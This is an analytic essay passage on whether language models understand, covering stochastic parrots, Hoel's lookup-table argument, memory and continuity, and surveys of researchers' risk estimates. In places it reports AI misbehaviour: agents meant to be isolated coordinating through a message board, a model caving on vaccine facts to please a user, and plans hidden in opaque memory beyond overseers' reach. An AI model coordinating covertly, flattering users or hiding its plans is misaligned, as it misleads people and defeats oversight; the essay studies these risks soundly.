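In January 2026, Bender argued in *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026) that the term "artificial intelligence" does not refer to any coherent set of technologies, existing or soon to exist. In May she said that "stochastic parrot" is a description, not a hypothesis, so it makes no sense to ask whether experiments have refuted it. She also conceded that models trained on images as well as text may meet the 2020 definition of meaning, though only in an extremely thin way.

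Mitchell's distinction is a clarification, because it follows from the definition of a language model that the 2021 paper gave before the newer systems existed. It also has a good independent justification, since a model that can run programs and receive the results has a source of information that text prediction lacks. But the distinction is hard to apply to a system that proves a theorem, because the checker only accepts or rejects, and the language model must produce every step. If the whole system is not a parrot, it is odd to insist that the language model is one. The error in logic that Mitchell describes is also real, but nobody is impressed by the invariant subspace proof because it reads fluently.

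Bender's concession about images is consistent with the 2020 paper, which had allowed for learning from photographs, but it includes no way to tell a thin grasp of meaning from a thicker one. A fair revision, unlike an evasive one, would include a new test, and without one no future model could show that it had moved from a thin grasp to a thicker one.

Calling "stochastic parrot" only a description is a retreat, because Bender and Koller had also made predictions, one of which soon failed. Descriptions can also be false, and Othello-GPT's internal board is evidence against this one, at least for small models of simple worlds. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* calls the phrase "undead" because some readings of it have been refuted, others still hold, and hardly anyone says which they mean.

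The retreat matters for judging danger because a hypothesis that models cannot do arithmetic, plan or solve new problems would give people some reason to think them harmless, while a description compatible with any performance gives none. Anyone who takes comfort from the phrase in 2026 is relying on a prediction that, according to Bender, was never part of it.

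## The objection that AI has no lasting memory or self

According to the continuity objection, a system without lasting memory or a lasting self does not really understand, however good its answers are. A language model can, for example, prove a new theorem and have no record of it a day later. People who raise the objection may mean that models stop learning when training ends, that they remember nothing from one conversation to the next, or that no single self persists across all their copies and conversations. These gaps have different causes, and developers have done more to close some than others.

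### What the models lack

A model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, stay fixed once training ends. If a doctor tells a hospital's diagnostic program that it has missed a heart attack, the program may correct that diagnosis, but it will be just as likely to miss the next one until its developers train it again.

The program can correct itself because the doctor's remark is in its context window, the text a model can take in at once. With every new message, the software gives the model the whole conversation so far. (Most systems save intermediate results to avoid repeating the calculation, but the output is the same.) When a conversation outgrows the window, the oldest text drops out, however important it was, as Natangelo (2025) explains in *The Narrative Continuity Test*. Longer windows take much more computation because the standard method compares each token with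 the others, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the comparisons.

A new conversation starts without any text from earlier ones. To compensate, many products save notes, such as "allergic to peanuts", and add the relevant ones to later conversations. Natangelo calls this retrieval rather than retention, because the model itself has stored nothing. That is accurate, though people who rely on a diary do something similar.

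The missing self is harder to define. Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, asks what "I" could refer to when a chatbot uses it. In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (Shanahan, 2025), he suggests that it could mean the weights, the program running in a data centre, the part of that program serving one user, or a single conversation. If a chatbot says "I am still learning, and our interaction will help me to improve", "I" can't mean the current conversation, which will end before any retraining. If the chatbot denies making a remark that it made in another window, "I" makes sense only as the current conversation. Shanahan thinks that we don't have to choose one meaning. In the film *Her*, an AI called Samantha knows that she is talking to 8,316 other people, but the chatbots Shanahan describes have no such knowledge because copies serving different users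 have no access to each other's conversations.

Khadangi (2026), in *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, raises the same difficulty about the sentence "The AI is afraid that it will be shut down." Before asking whether the AI is afraid, we need to know which process "it" refers to and which later process would count as the same one. Khadangi also tested models with public weights and found that a copy of a running model's state behaved identically to the original when both received the same random numbers. Behaviour alone therefore cannot show whether the original process is still running or a copy has replaced it.

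By late 2026 developers had done more about memory than about the lack of a lasting self. Software could keep notes over days of work, and GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on the ARC games when it also kept its private reasoning, which showed how much memory matters. The weights of standard products still did not change during use. Running more copies at once had, if anything, made it harder to say which one is "the AI".

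### Hoel's lookup table

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel thinks that the lack of learning is decisive for consciousness. Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, does not assume that any particular theory of consciousness is true. He asks what a scientific theory of it would have to be like. Such a theory predicts what a system experiences from its inner workings, for instance from a brain scan. Researchers then compare the prediction with what they infer from behaviour, such as a person's report of seeing red. The argument goes roughly like this:

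1. A good theory must be testable, so its predictions must be able to conflict with the evidence from behaviour. If they conflict with it nearly every time, the theory is false.
2. A model with fixed weights and a limited context window has a finite number of possible inputs. A lookup table could therefore list the model's response to every one of them.
3. Suppose a theory says that the model is conscious and the table is not, perhaps because the model has many layers. If we swap the table in, it also reports seeing red. The evidence is the same but the prediction has changed, so the theory is now wrong about every report.
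4. Suppose instead that the theory says both are conscious. A table has nothing but inputs and outputs, so the theory must rest on these alone. But they are also the evidence, so no experiment could ever contradict the theory.
5. No good theory, then, says that the model is conscious.

Hoel concludes that language models are not conscious. The argument compares a language model to a lookup table, which is related to Block's machine, and uses a neural network with a single hidden layer as an intermediate case to show how similar the two are. Such a network can imitate any fixed model if it is wide enough, and if it has one unit for every possible input, it is a lookup table.

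The argument doesn't apply to people because they keep learning. A person will answer the same question differently before and after a lesson, so a fixed table cannot replace them for long. If we give the table a memory that changes its answers, it becomes a learner too. If we instead feed it the person's whole history with each question, it no longer gets the same input as the person. Hoel says a chatbot is like the table in this last case, since it receives the entire conversation again with every message.

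A theory of consciousness based on learning can also be tested, because the changes that learning makes inside a person may not show in their behavior. For example, someone may have learned the way to the station but not yet had a reason to go there. Hoel therefore thinks that a theory of consciousness should involve learning that occurs during every experience. He leaves open whether a model might be conscious while its developers are training it.

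Step 3 is the easiest to resist. Nobody treats a recording of "I'm in pain" as evidence that the loudspeaker is in pain, because we know how the sound came about. Someone could likewise take a model's report seriously and ignore the table's. Hoel replies that the evidence for a model's consciousness comes almost entirely from its outputs, and the table produces the same outputs. We would therefore need a reason to treat the two differently that doesn't already assume a theory of consciousness. How a report came about looks like such a reason, at least in the case of the loudspeaker.

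*Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious* objects that nobody could build the lookup table. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context window of only 1,000 tokens, it would need 10<sup>5000</sup> entries. Hoel thinks physically impossible systems can still matter when we reason about what would falsify a theory. But it is odd to call a theory false because of an experiment that nobody could run.

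Another reply, *Did Erik Hoel just disprove LLM consciousness?*, says the proof implicitly assumes that illusionism and interactionist dualism are false. Illusionists think there is no inner experience beyond the mechanisms that make us report it. Interactionist dualists think the mind is not physical but moves physical things. Hoel rejects theories that no experiment could contradict, partly because there would otherwise be no informative science of consciousness. The reply compares this reasoning to that of Victorian ghost researchers who refuse to consider that there are no ghosts because that would leave them without an informative theory of ghosts.

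Hoel replied in the comments that both views are "seriously extreme" and that language models would not be conscious under either. But illusionism also implies that people are not conscious in that sense, and the argument was meant to distinguish people from chatbots. A follow-up, *Why "A Disproof of LLM Consciousness" fails*, adds that Hoel never defines consciousness.

Hoel also says that his proof covers only a "baseline" model without extra software. A model combined with a file of notes that it keeps updating does answer differently after new experiences. Hoel counts a system as a learner if its inputs change its internal states and, through them, its later answers. Whether the combination counts as a learner therefore depends on whether the file is part of the system, which is much the same dispute as the one over the systems reply to Searle.

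Even if the proof is sound, it shows only that models lack understanding in the sense of conscious grasp. Hoel calls them intelligent, and the five steps don't show that they cannot explain or apply ideas. He did speculate, in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Proving (literally) that ChatGPT isn't conscious*, that models remain "pale shadows of real human intellectual work" because they lack consciousness. Within a year, models had settled open problems that mathematicians had been unable to settle for decades, so at least some intellectual work of that kind needs neither consciousness nor weights that change in use.

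Hoel's argument also does not show whether AI is dangerous. It begins with a table and a model that have exactly the same outputs, so if both were connected to a power station, they would send it the same commands and do the same damage. Hoel was worried that people would give chatbots a moral status they do not deserve, or develop delusions about them. He did not use his conclusion to argue that AI is harmless.

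### Amnesia and the continuity test

People can also lose their memory without losing their understanding. In 1953, when Henry Molaison was 27, surgeons treated his epilepsy by removing tissue from both sides of his brain, including much of the hippocampus. From then until his death in 2008, he could form almost no new memories of events. He still understood English and could hold a conversation, do crosswords and enjoy a joke, but he forgot all of it within minutes.

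Molaison's case is a good answer to the claim that understanding requires memory from one conversation to the next. It is less useful against the claim that understanding requires learning, because he could still learn some things. Over three days he became much better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, although each day he had no memory of trying it before. Hoel could say that Molaison's brain still changed with every experience, while a model's weights stay fixed. Shanahan points out that various clinical conditions disrupt the unity of the self in people too.

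Natangelo, a cancer doctor in Milan, proposes a "Narrative Continuity Test" of whether a system remains the same conversational partner over time. It has five parts:

- **Situated memory.** If a user mentions a food allergy in the first session, the system takes it into account when planning meals in the fifth, without a reminder.
- **Goal persistence.** The system keeps to aims such as accuracy when the user would rather hear something else.
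- **Autonomous self-correction.** It notices its own mistakes, and its corrections last.
- **Stable style and positions.** It does not change its manner or its views without good reason, and says so when it does.
- **Persona and role.** It stays within the role it has declared.

A system has to manage all five together. Natangelo argues that current designs cannot, and that larger models and longer context windows will not help because the fault is in the design.

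His medical example concerns favism, an inherited condition in which certain drugs can destroy red blood cells. A user who has told the system they have favism reports signs of a bladder infection. The system suggests aspirin. When the user says they cannot take it because of their favism, the system suggests nitrofurantoin, which carries the same kind of warning.

This is a serious failure, but not really a failure of memory. The user's objection was in the previous message, so the model had it in its context window. The same is true of another of Natangelo's examples, in which a model says that vaccines do not cause autism, then backs down three turns later when the user disagrees. More memory would not fix either failure, though better medical reasoning and less training to please users might. A hospital would want a program to pass all five parts, but they are too strict as a test of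 understanding, since many people who understand a subject well still back down to avoid an argument.

Natangelo also sets no test procedure or pass mark, so a machine can't yet pass or fail. The allergy example could easily become a test, and a system with well-kept notes might pass it. Natangelo would then have to decide whether that counts, having described such notes as giving only the appearance of remembering.

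### Patel's video editor

Some people raise the objection on practical grounds. In a 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, host Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem". He had spent perhaps a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts and choose clips, and rated them five out of ten. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing many small things for themselves.

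Patel compared using a model to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student tries to play once, makes a mistake and leaves. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. However good the notes become, no student will learn that way. Patel found that a model could pick up his taste during a session but lost it when the session ended. Software that summarised long sessions did not solve the problem. A programming tool would undo an improvement it had worked out with him, because the summary had left out the reason for it.

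Patel therefore expected slow progress at first. He thought that if AI stopped improving, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear, and he gave even odds that by 2032 an AI could learn a job as easily as a person does. But he wrote that preparing for a hostile superintelligence in 2028 still made sense, because his estimates were very uncertain.

Two replies to the essay questioned how deep the problem was. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought that people at work learn mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. On this view, models are worse at judging their own work and need many more examples, but humans have no special way of learning that models lack. A contributor to *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, expected continual learning by the end of 2028 because AI would by then be doing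 much of the research needed to invent it.

Patel was still unconvinced in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025). He pointed out that AI companies were paying for exercises to teach models to use a web browser or a spreadsheet. He argued that this made little sense if the companies were close to building something that learned like a person.

On 13 November 2026, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence "at least the better part of a decade" away. He now expected AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

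One reason was that AI was already speeding up AI research. METR, an independent evaluator, had spent three months inside Anthropic and found that progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year before, mostly because of AI. Anthropic reported that Claude led over 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February.

The other reason was AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 a model solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in the subject, in 88 hours. Patel thought AI research rewards the same mixture of "incredible persistence and a superhuman capacity to connect ideas". Such research may suit machines even better than mathematics does, because mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while AI companies mainly want to know what works.

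He did not say that models had learned to learn. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he said of GPT-6: "It can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor." He had kept his old test, and machines still failed it, but he now expected them to pass it sooner because he thought automated research would supply the missing abilities. An *AI 2027* contributor had made much the same argument in a comment on his June 2025 essay.

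Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubted Patel's forecast in a discussion that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. He said the main question was whether better AI could keep speeding up research while the supply of chips and real-world data stayed about the same. The forecast required each improvement to lead to further ones for a long time, giving perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thought the evidence "not sufficient to give high credence to that" and put the chance at 10 to 20 percent over the next three years. His median date for full automation was 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, put the chance above 50 percent and expected weaknesses such as the need for so much data to "melt away relatively quickly".

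Patel's evidence is strongest for work that a computer can check, and Erdil's doubt is about other kinds of work. Doubling the speed of well-defined tasks is much less than making ten years of progress in six months. A computer also can't check a video editor's work in the way it checks a proof, because what matters is what Patel and his audience like. Patel answers that learning methods often turn out to be general, as when a design invented for translation proved good at generating images. Such precedents do not guarantee that the same thing will happen on his schedule.

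### Whether forgetting makes AI safer

The reassuring inference has some force here, because the objection concerns what a system can do rather than what it feels. A system has to remember a scheme to carry it out over months. Natangelo writes that models form their objectives anew from the latest prompt, and a program that forgets every patient at the end of the day can hardly deceive a hospital for a year. Frozen weights also make testing more useful, because people use the same model that developers tested before release. A model that kept learning after release might pass every test and still change substantially within months.

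Notes can replace much of what memory does. In the film *Memento*, a man who cannot form new memories hunts his wife's killer using photographs, written notes and tattoos. He makes a lot of progress, and ends up killing a man because of a misleading note he left for himself. An AI agent that saves its plans to a file can likewise resume them the next day. Khadangi's tests suggest that even a different running process can do this, since a copy started from the same saved state carries on in the same way.

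Copies can also share work. In August 2026 METR reported that AI agents meant to be isolated from one another had coordinated through a message board. Copies may not always need to communicate, because they all have the same weights. If training had left a model with a harmful aim, every copy would have it from the start and keep it. In this respect a frozen model is more constant than a person, so the claim that models never change is hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing about them lasts.

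An AI system can cause some kinds of harm with hardly any memory. Knight Capital's faulty trading software did its damage in under an hour. A diagnostic program that cannot learn from its mistakes may repeat the same mistake in every hospital that uses it. This is a good reason to draw the cautionary inference.

Notes do have one advantage over memory. People can read them, so an overseer can search an agent's files for signs of a plan and delete them. This protection would weaken if developers let models store their thoughts as long lists of numbers instead of words. Greenblatt thought something like this might be the route to better continual learning, and warned that it would greatly increase the risk of AI acting against people's wishes.

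Any safety that comes from AI's lack of continual learning will end if developers succeed in adding it, as they are trying to do. Patel pointed out in 2025 that copies of a model that learned on the job could pool what they learned, so one AI would in effect learn every job in the world at once. He thought such an AI might become a superintelligence quite quickly, without any further advance in its design. A commenter on the Dwarkesh Podcast found the prospect of models with this ability "far scarier and wilder" because models are already so powerful without it.

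## What surveys of researchers show

Famous researchers hold every combination of views about machine understanding and catastrophe. In a 2022 survey, the same people answered questions on both topics, so the results can show how common each combination is. Later surveys of experts have covered danger in much more detail, but their questions have been about machines' goals and abilities, not about understanding.

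### Language researchers before ChatGPT

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) was the source of the even split that Mitchell and Krakauer described. It surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. The survey ran in May and June 2022, about six months before ChatGPT appeared. Of the 480 people who completed it, the results cover the 327 who had co-authored at least two papers in the field's main venues in the previous three years. About 6,300 people met that criterion, so roughly one in twenty of them took part.

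Respondents read 32 statements and marked whether they agreed, weakly agreed, weakly disagreed or disagreed. The survey offered no neutral answer, though respondents could decline to take a side. They also guessed how many of their colleagues would agree.

| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Some model trained only on text could understand language | 51% | 49% |
| Some model trained on images or other data as well could understand language | 67% | 60% |
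| Text-only tests can measure how well a model understands | 36% | 47% |
| Recent work is a significant step towards AGI | 57% | 57% |
| AI could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | 57% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% | 37% |

The first statement was easy to agree with because it concerned some possible model, with enough data and computing power, that "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Someone could accept that and still think that GPT-3 understood nothing. Michael and colleagues left "understand" undefined and told respondents to use the word as they thought the field should. Many complained about this, though no more than 5 percent rejected any of the statements about understanding as ill-posed. The 51 percent may therefore include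 some people who took "understand" to mean drawing inferences and others who took it to mean conscious grasp.

Judging from the gaps between the first three figures, at least 16 percent of respondents seem to have thought that text alone could not be enough for understanding, but that text with images or other data could be. This is close to the position of Bender and Koller, who had allowed for learning from photographs. At least 15 percent thought that a model could learn to understand from text, but that no text-only test could measure whether it had.

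The sample also overrepresented the United States, where 58 percent of respondents lived, compared with 35 percent of the members of the field's main association. Hardly any respondents lived in China or India. This matters because 61 percent of the Americans said understanding was possible for a text-only model, compared with 31 percent of the Europeans. If Americans had made up 35 percent of the sample, and the rest had answered as the non-American respondents did, the total would have been about 46 percent instead of 51.

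Respondents disputed the statement about catastrophe more than most other statements. Some thought the comparison to nuclear war was too extreme and would have agreed with a milder statement. Some thought nobody would give a machine the power to launch missiles, while others pointed out that a mistaken warning from a minor system could be enough to cause a catastrophe in a tense moment. Others objected to the word "decisions" because people choose the training data, design and uses of every AI system, so any decision is really theirs. This objection resembles Searle's view that computers have no agency. It may have led a few respondents to disagree with the statement even though they did not think AI was safe.

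### The link between understanding and catastrophe

Michael and colleagues used Spearman's correlation to measure how strongly the answers to each pair of questions were related. This method ranks people by how much they agree with each of two statements and compares the rankings. The correlation is +1 if the order is the same, −1 if it is reversed and 0 if there is no consistent relation.

Respondents who believed that a text-only model could understand language were more likely to believe that recent work was a step towards AGI (correlation 0.42). If we reduce both answers to a yes or a no, a correlation of that size would mean that about 77 percent of those who thought such understanding possible saw recent work as a step towards AGI, compared with about 36 percent of the others. Respondents who thought such understanding possible were also less likely to think that the field focused too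 much on building larger models (−0.35).

The paper lists the 20 strongest correlations between questions from different parts of the survey, all at least 0.28 in size. The questions on understanding and catastrophe were in different parts, and their correlation is not on the list, so it must lie between about −0.28 and +0.28. The exact figure is not in print because the paper shows the other correlations only as a grid of colours without numbers, and Michael and colleagues promised not to publish individual answers.

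A correlation within that range could still be substantial. The list also omits the link between finding catastrophe plausible and expecting language research to do good in future, yet 32 percent of those who expected it to do good found catastrophe plausible, against 60 percent of those who did not. Opinion on whether models understand was evenly divided, so a correlation just under 0.28 would mean a gap of about 27 percentage points. As many as 49 percent of those who credited models with understanding could have found catastrophe plausible, compared with 22 percent of those who did not, or the reverse.

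The other correlations don't show whether researchers who believed in machine understanding were also more likely to find catastrophe plausible. Both views correlated positively with belief in progress towards AGI, but two views can each correlate with a third without correlating with each other. If the correlation between belief in progress and finding catastrophe plausible was 0.3, for example, the one between understanding and catastrophe could be anywhere from −0.74 to +0.99.

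Michael and colleagues also used principal component analysis to look for larger groups of answers that varied together. This method finds the combination of answers that accounts for the most variation between people, then the combination that accounts for the most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first combination, which they called "scaling maximalism", combined belief in machine understanding with enthusiasm for large models and a lack of concern about their carbon emissions. Concern about catastrophe was prominent only in the third, "deep learning pessimism", alongside the views that most research in the field was dubious and that its future effects would not be good.

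These combinations are poor predictors of an individual researcher's views, since the first accounts for only 11.7 percent of the variation and the third for 5.2 percent. The paper also lists only the five strongest answers in each combination, so answers about catastrophe could have contributed less strongly to the first. Still, the combinations make it unlikely that the field was split between researchers who thought machines were both intelligent and dangerous and researchers who thought they were neither.

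The differences between men and women also suggest that denying machines understanding does not generally make people feel safe. Among women, 37 percent thought that a text-only model could understand language, compared with 58 percent of men. Yet 46 percent of women found catastrophe plausible, compared with 36 percent of respondents overall.

However, a difference between groups can hide the opposite pattern within each group. If 60 percent of the women who credited models with understanding found catastrophe plausible, and 38 percent of the women who did not, the total for women would still be 46 percent. Women may have been more worried for reasons other than their views on understanding. Among respondents who said they belonged to an under-represented minority, the figure was 53 percent, and Michael and colleagues suggest that both groups had in mind the harm that technology has already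 done to people like them.

Denying understanding did go with greater concern about one harm, the carbon footprint of large models. People who doubted that even a model trained on images could understand language were more likely to call the footprint a major concern (believing that such a model could understand correlated at −0.28 with this concern). "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" had combined these two views a year earlier.

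Even an exact coefficient would not show which belief led to the other, or whether something else, such as a general dislike of hype, led to both.

A correlation of zero would be hard to interpret too, because the reassuring and cautionary inferences could cancel out. Suppose 50 researchers deny that models understand, and 18 of them would fear a catastrophe if they didn't hold that view. The denial reassures nine of those 18 but alarms nine of the other 32, who now expect somebody to put an incompetent machine in charge of something important. The number of worried researchers is still 18, so the survey would show no link, although the denial changed 18 people's minds about the risk. To detect this, those running the survey would have to ask respondents why they are worried or calm.

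### Tools and agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, came closer to asking for reasons. A language model extracted objections from 42 interviews in which AI researchers had responded to the standard arguments for existential risk, and Field turned the nine main objections into survey statements. The claim that machines do not understand is not among them. The closest is that future AIs will be "tools without their own goals or drives".

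Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10 percent) replied. The respondents scored each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The five statements below had some of the strongest connections with one another, and the last three columns give average scores.

| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
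|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

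The first three beliefs tended to go together, and Field calls this cluster the view of AI as a controllable tool. The last two formed another cluster, the view of AI as an uncontrollable agent. People who saw AI as a tool also wanted AGI sooner. But the clusters are tendencies rather than separate groups. Since 77 percent thought researchers should be concerned and 43 percent thought people overstate the risks, at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

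This is evidence that experts who expect machines to lack goals worry less, as Searle did. But someone can expect that without agreeing with Searle that machines understand nothing. One respondent wrote that current language models "have a broad understanding, but lack depth", and that they have no motivations or objectives of their own. If the respondent took comfort from anything, it was this lack of objectives. Field's results therefore can't show whether the experts who saw AI as a tool thought it understood anything.

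Field also asked how well people knew some ideas from AI safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the idea behind Russell's claim that capable systems would try to keep themselves running. Sixty-three percent had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21 percent knew it well or fairly well. People who knew it better tended to agree less that others overstate catastrophic risks, though the correlation was only −0.23. Another idea was scalable oversight, which means ways for people to keep checking AI systems that become more capable than humans. Among those who knew it at least fairly well, 15 percent thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

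Field suggests that some doubt about the risks comes from unfamiliarity with this research rather than disagreement with it. That is possible, but people who already find the danger plausible also have more reason to read about it. Safety researchers, about 9 percent of the sample, may also account for part of the correlation, because they knew the terms and were much more worried than everyone else. Most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the study. It would help to know whether the link holds among academics alone.

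Field tried to test directly how reading affects concern. Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading one of four randomly assigned texts: an excerpt by Stuart Russell on the problem of controlling AI, an older warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy about several technologies, a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a WIRED article about AI that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Concern rose slightly, but the rise could have been due to chance, and the warnings had no more effect than the WIRED article.

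The experiment is only weak evidence against the idea that low concern comes mainly from lack of knowledge. If it did, a good introduction to the subject should have made some difference, but the texts took less than five minutes to read, and only 87 people got far enough to rate the statements again. That is about 22 for each text, too few to detect anything but a large effect. The experiment also doesn't show what would happen if people changed their minds about whether machines understand, because none of the texts was chosen to do that.

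The low response rate is a further problem. If people who care about AI safety were more likely to open Field's email, the 77 percent is too high. A different mix of respondents could also change the correlations, but the direction is harder to guess.

### Five percent

The best-known figure for researchers' fears comes from AI Impacts, a group that has surveyed researchers who have published on AI since 2016. It asked them to divide 100 percent probability among possible long-run effects of very advanced AI, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as an example of the worst. The median answer for the worst outcome was 5 percent in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The share who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from just under half in 2016 to 69 percent in 2022 and 70 percent in 2023.

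The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, more than any before it. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, half of them gave at least a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power.

The median stayed at 5 percent while language models went from writing barely coherent sentences to passing professional exams. Researchers may have kept redefining intelligence and so never become alarmed. They may also have expected this progress, or chosen 5 percent as a round number for "unlikely but not negligible". A median also doesn't reflect how far the other answers are from it, so it would still have been 5 percent if everyone who answered 10 percent in 2016 had answered 50 percent in 2023. Support for safety research rose, mostly before ChatGPT, which suggests that attitudes did change.

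In 2023, AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people to take its survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many were written from the perspective of an "AI-doomer", and that the focus was on how much to worry instead of on careful analysis of the risks. For some questions, respondents had to assume that somebody will eventually build a machine that can outperform people at every task, which not every researcher believes.

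This assumption could matter a lot. A researcher who thinks there is a 50 percent chance of such a machine, and a 5 percent chance of disaster if it exists, puts the overall chance of disaster from it at 2.5 percent. A headline that reports the overall chance as 5 percent doubles the researcher's estimate. The exaggeration is far greater for someone who thinks such a machine is almost impossible.

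The assumption also makes these surveys a poor way to detect the reassuring inference. Some sceptics may be calm because they think machines will never understand enough to do everything people can. AI Impacts asked them to assume that machines will one day do everything people can, and then to estimate the danger. They might answer 5 percent or even 20, and readers of the results would not know that they weren't worried.

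Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the AI Impacts survey because its questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. He thought such vague ideas distracted from more urgent problems. Margaret Mitchell ignored her invitation, as she usually does with requests from strangers. She suspected that the people who answer are more junior or especially keen to have their opinions heard, and she noted that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Several critics also pointed out that some of AI Impacts' funding came from supporters of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the gravest threats to humanity.

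Katja Grace, who leads research at AI Impacts, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. She also noted that she had written a well-known piece on the arguments against expecting AI to cause human extinction. Her first point is a good one, because an estimate from people who have not analysed a risk carefully is still evidence of what they think, even if it is poor evidence of how large the risk is.

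Open questions give a very different impression. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) discusses a University College London survey in which researchers named their own concerns, mostly problems such as misinformation, job losses and surveillance. This doesn't contradict the median of 5 percent, because people can take a risk seriously without it being the first one they think of. The concerns they name first are a better guide to what has their attention than to what they believe, which is better judged from the probabilities they give when asked.

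### Expert panels in 2025 and 2026

Newer panels address part of Dietterich's criticism by having members explain their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, started one in June 2025 and surveys its members every few months. They include AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", most of whom earned the title by predicting world events unusually accurately in tournaments. In the first three rounds, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote a total of more than 460,000 words of explanation.

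The ninth round, in May and June 2026, was about harm. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event by the end of 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters put it at 70 percent. Both groups most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure, and an AI could make such errors without understanding anything.

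For a global catastrophe, the institute asked about two possible futures. In one, progress is slow, and by 2030 AI is only a capable assistant. In the other it is rapid, and AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. A catastrophe meant that more than 10 percent of the people alive would die within five years, with AI as the cause. The median expert gave these chances:

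| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

This is better evidence about the reassuring inference than the AI Impacts figures, although it does not mention understanding. The same experts gave estimates for both futures, so the difference between the columns can't be due to optimists answering one question and pessimists the other. They thought AI would be about five times as dangerous this century if it became very capable soon. Anyone who denies that machines have functional understanding, and so expects slow progress, has a reason to give a lower estimate. But the median expert did not think a limited machine was harmless, and gave a 2 percent chance that AI would kill more than 800 million people by 2100 even if progress was slow. For someone who denies only that machines are conscious, the table gives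 no reason to choose one column over the other.

We can't combine the columns into a single estimate without knowing how likely rapid progress is. In an earlier round, respondents predicted that 23 percent of the panel would, in 2030, choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to reality. That figure can't serve as the probability of rapid progress, because someone could be certain that 23 percent would choose the scenario while also being certain that those panelists would be wrong. Commenters pointed out the problem under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), and the institute corrected its report.

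Researchers at the University of Queensland and MIT ran another panel in late 2025, using the Delphi method. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* explains that experts rated each risk anonymously, saw how the others reasoned and then revised their answers, over three rounds. University of Queensland's *Preprint warns of catastrophic AI risks if no action is taken* presents anonymity as a way to limit the influence of personal interests. Anonymity also makes it easier for experts to change their minds without embarrassment. But people who have read one another's arguments no longer give independent opinions, so agreement in the last round is weaker evidence than the same agreement in the first.

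In an earlier project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group, all experts in the subject, put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. Months of structured argument hardly narrowed the gap.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) looks for the sources of such disagreements in arguments about AI made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and 2026. It uses several language models to break down the arguments and sort their premises into five types: current facts, forecasts, causes, values and definitions. It then pairs optimists with pessimists about existential risk and identifies the premises that actually divide each pair. Of these premises, 40 percent are about causes, 26 percent about forecasts, 11 percent about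 values and only about 4 percent about definitions.

The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure, neither of which depends on what "understand" means.

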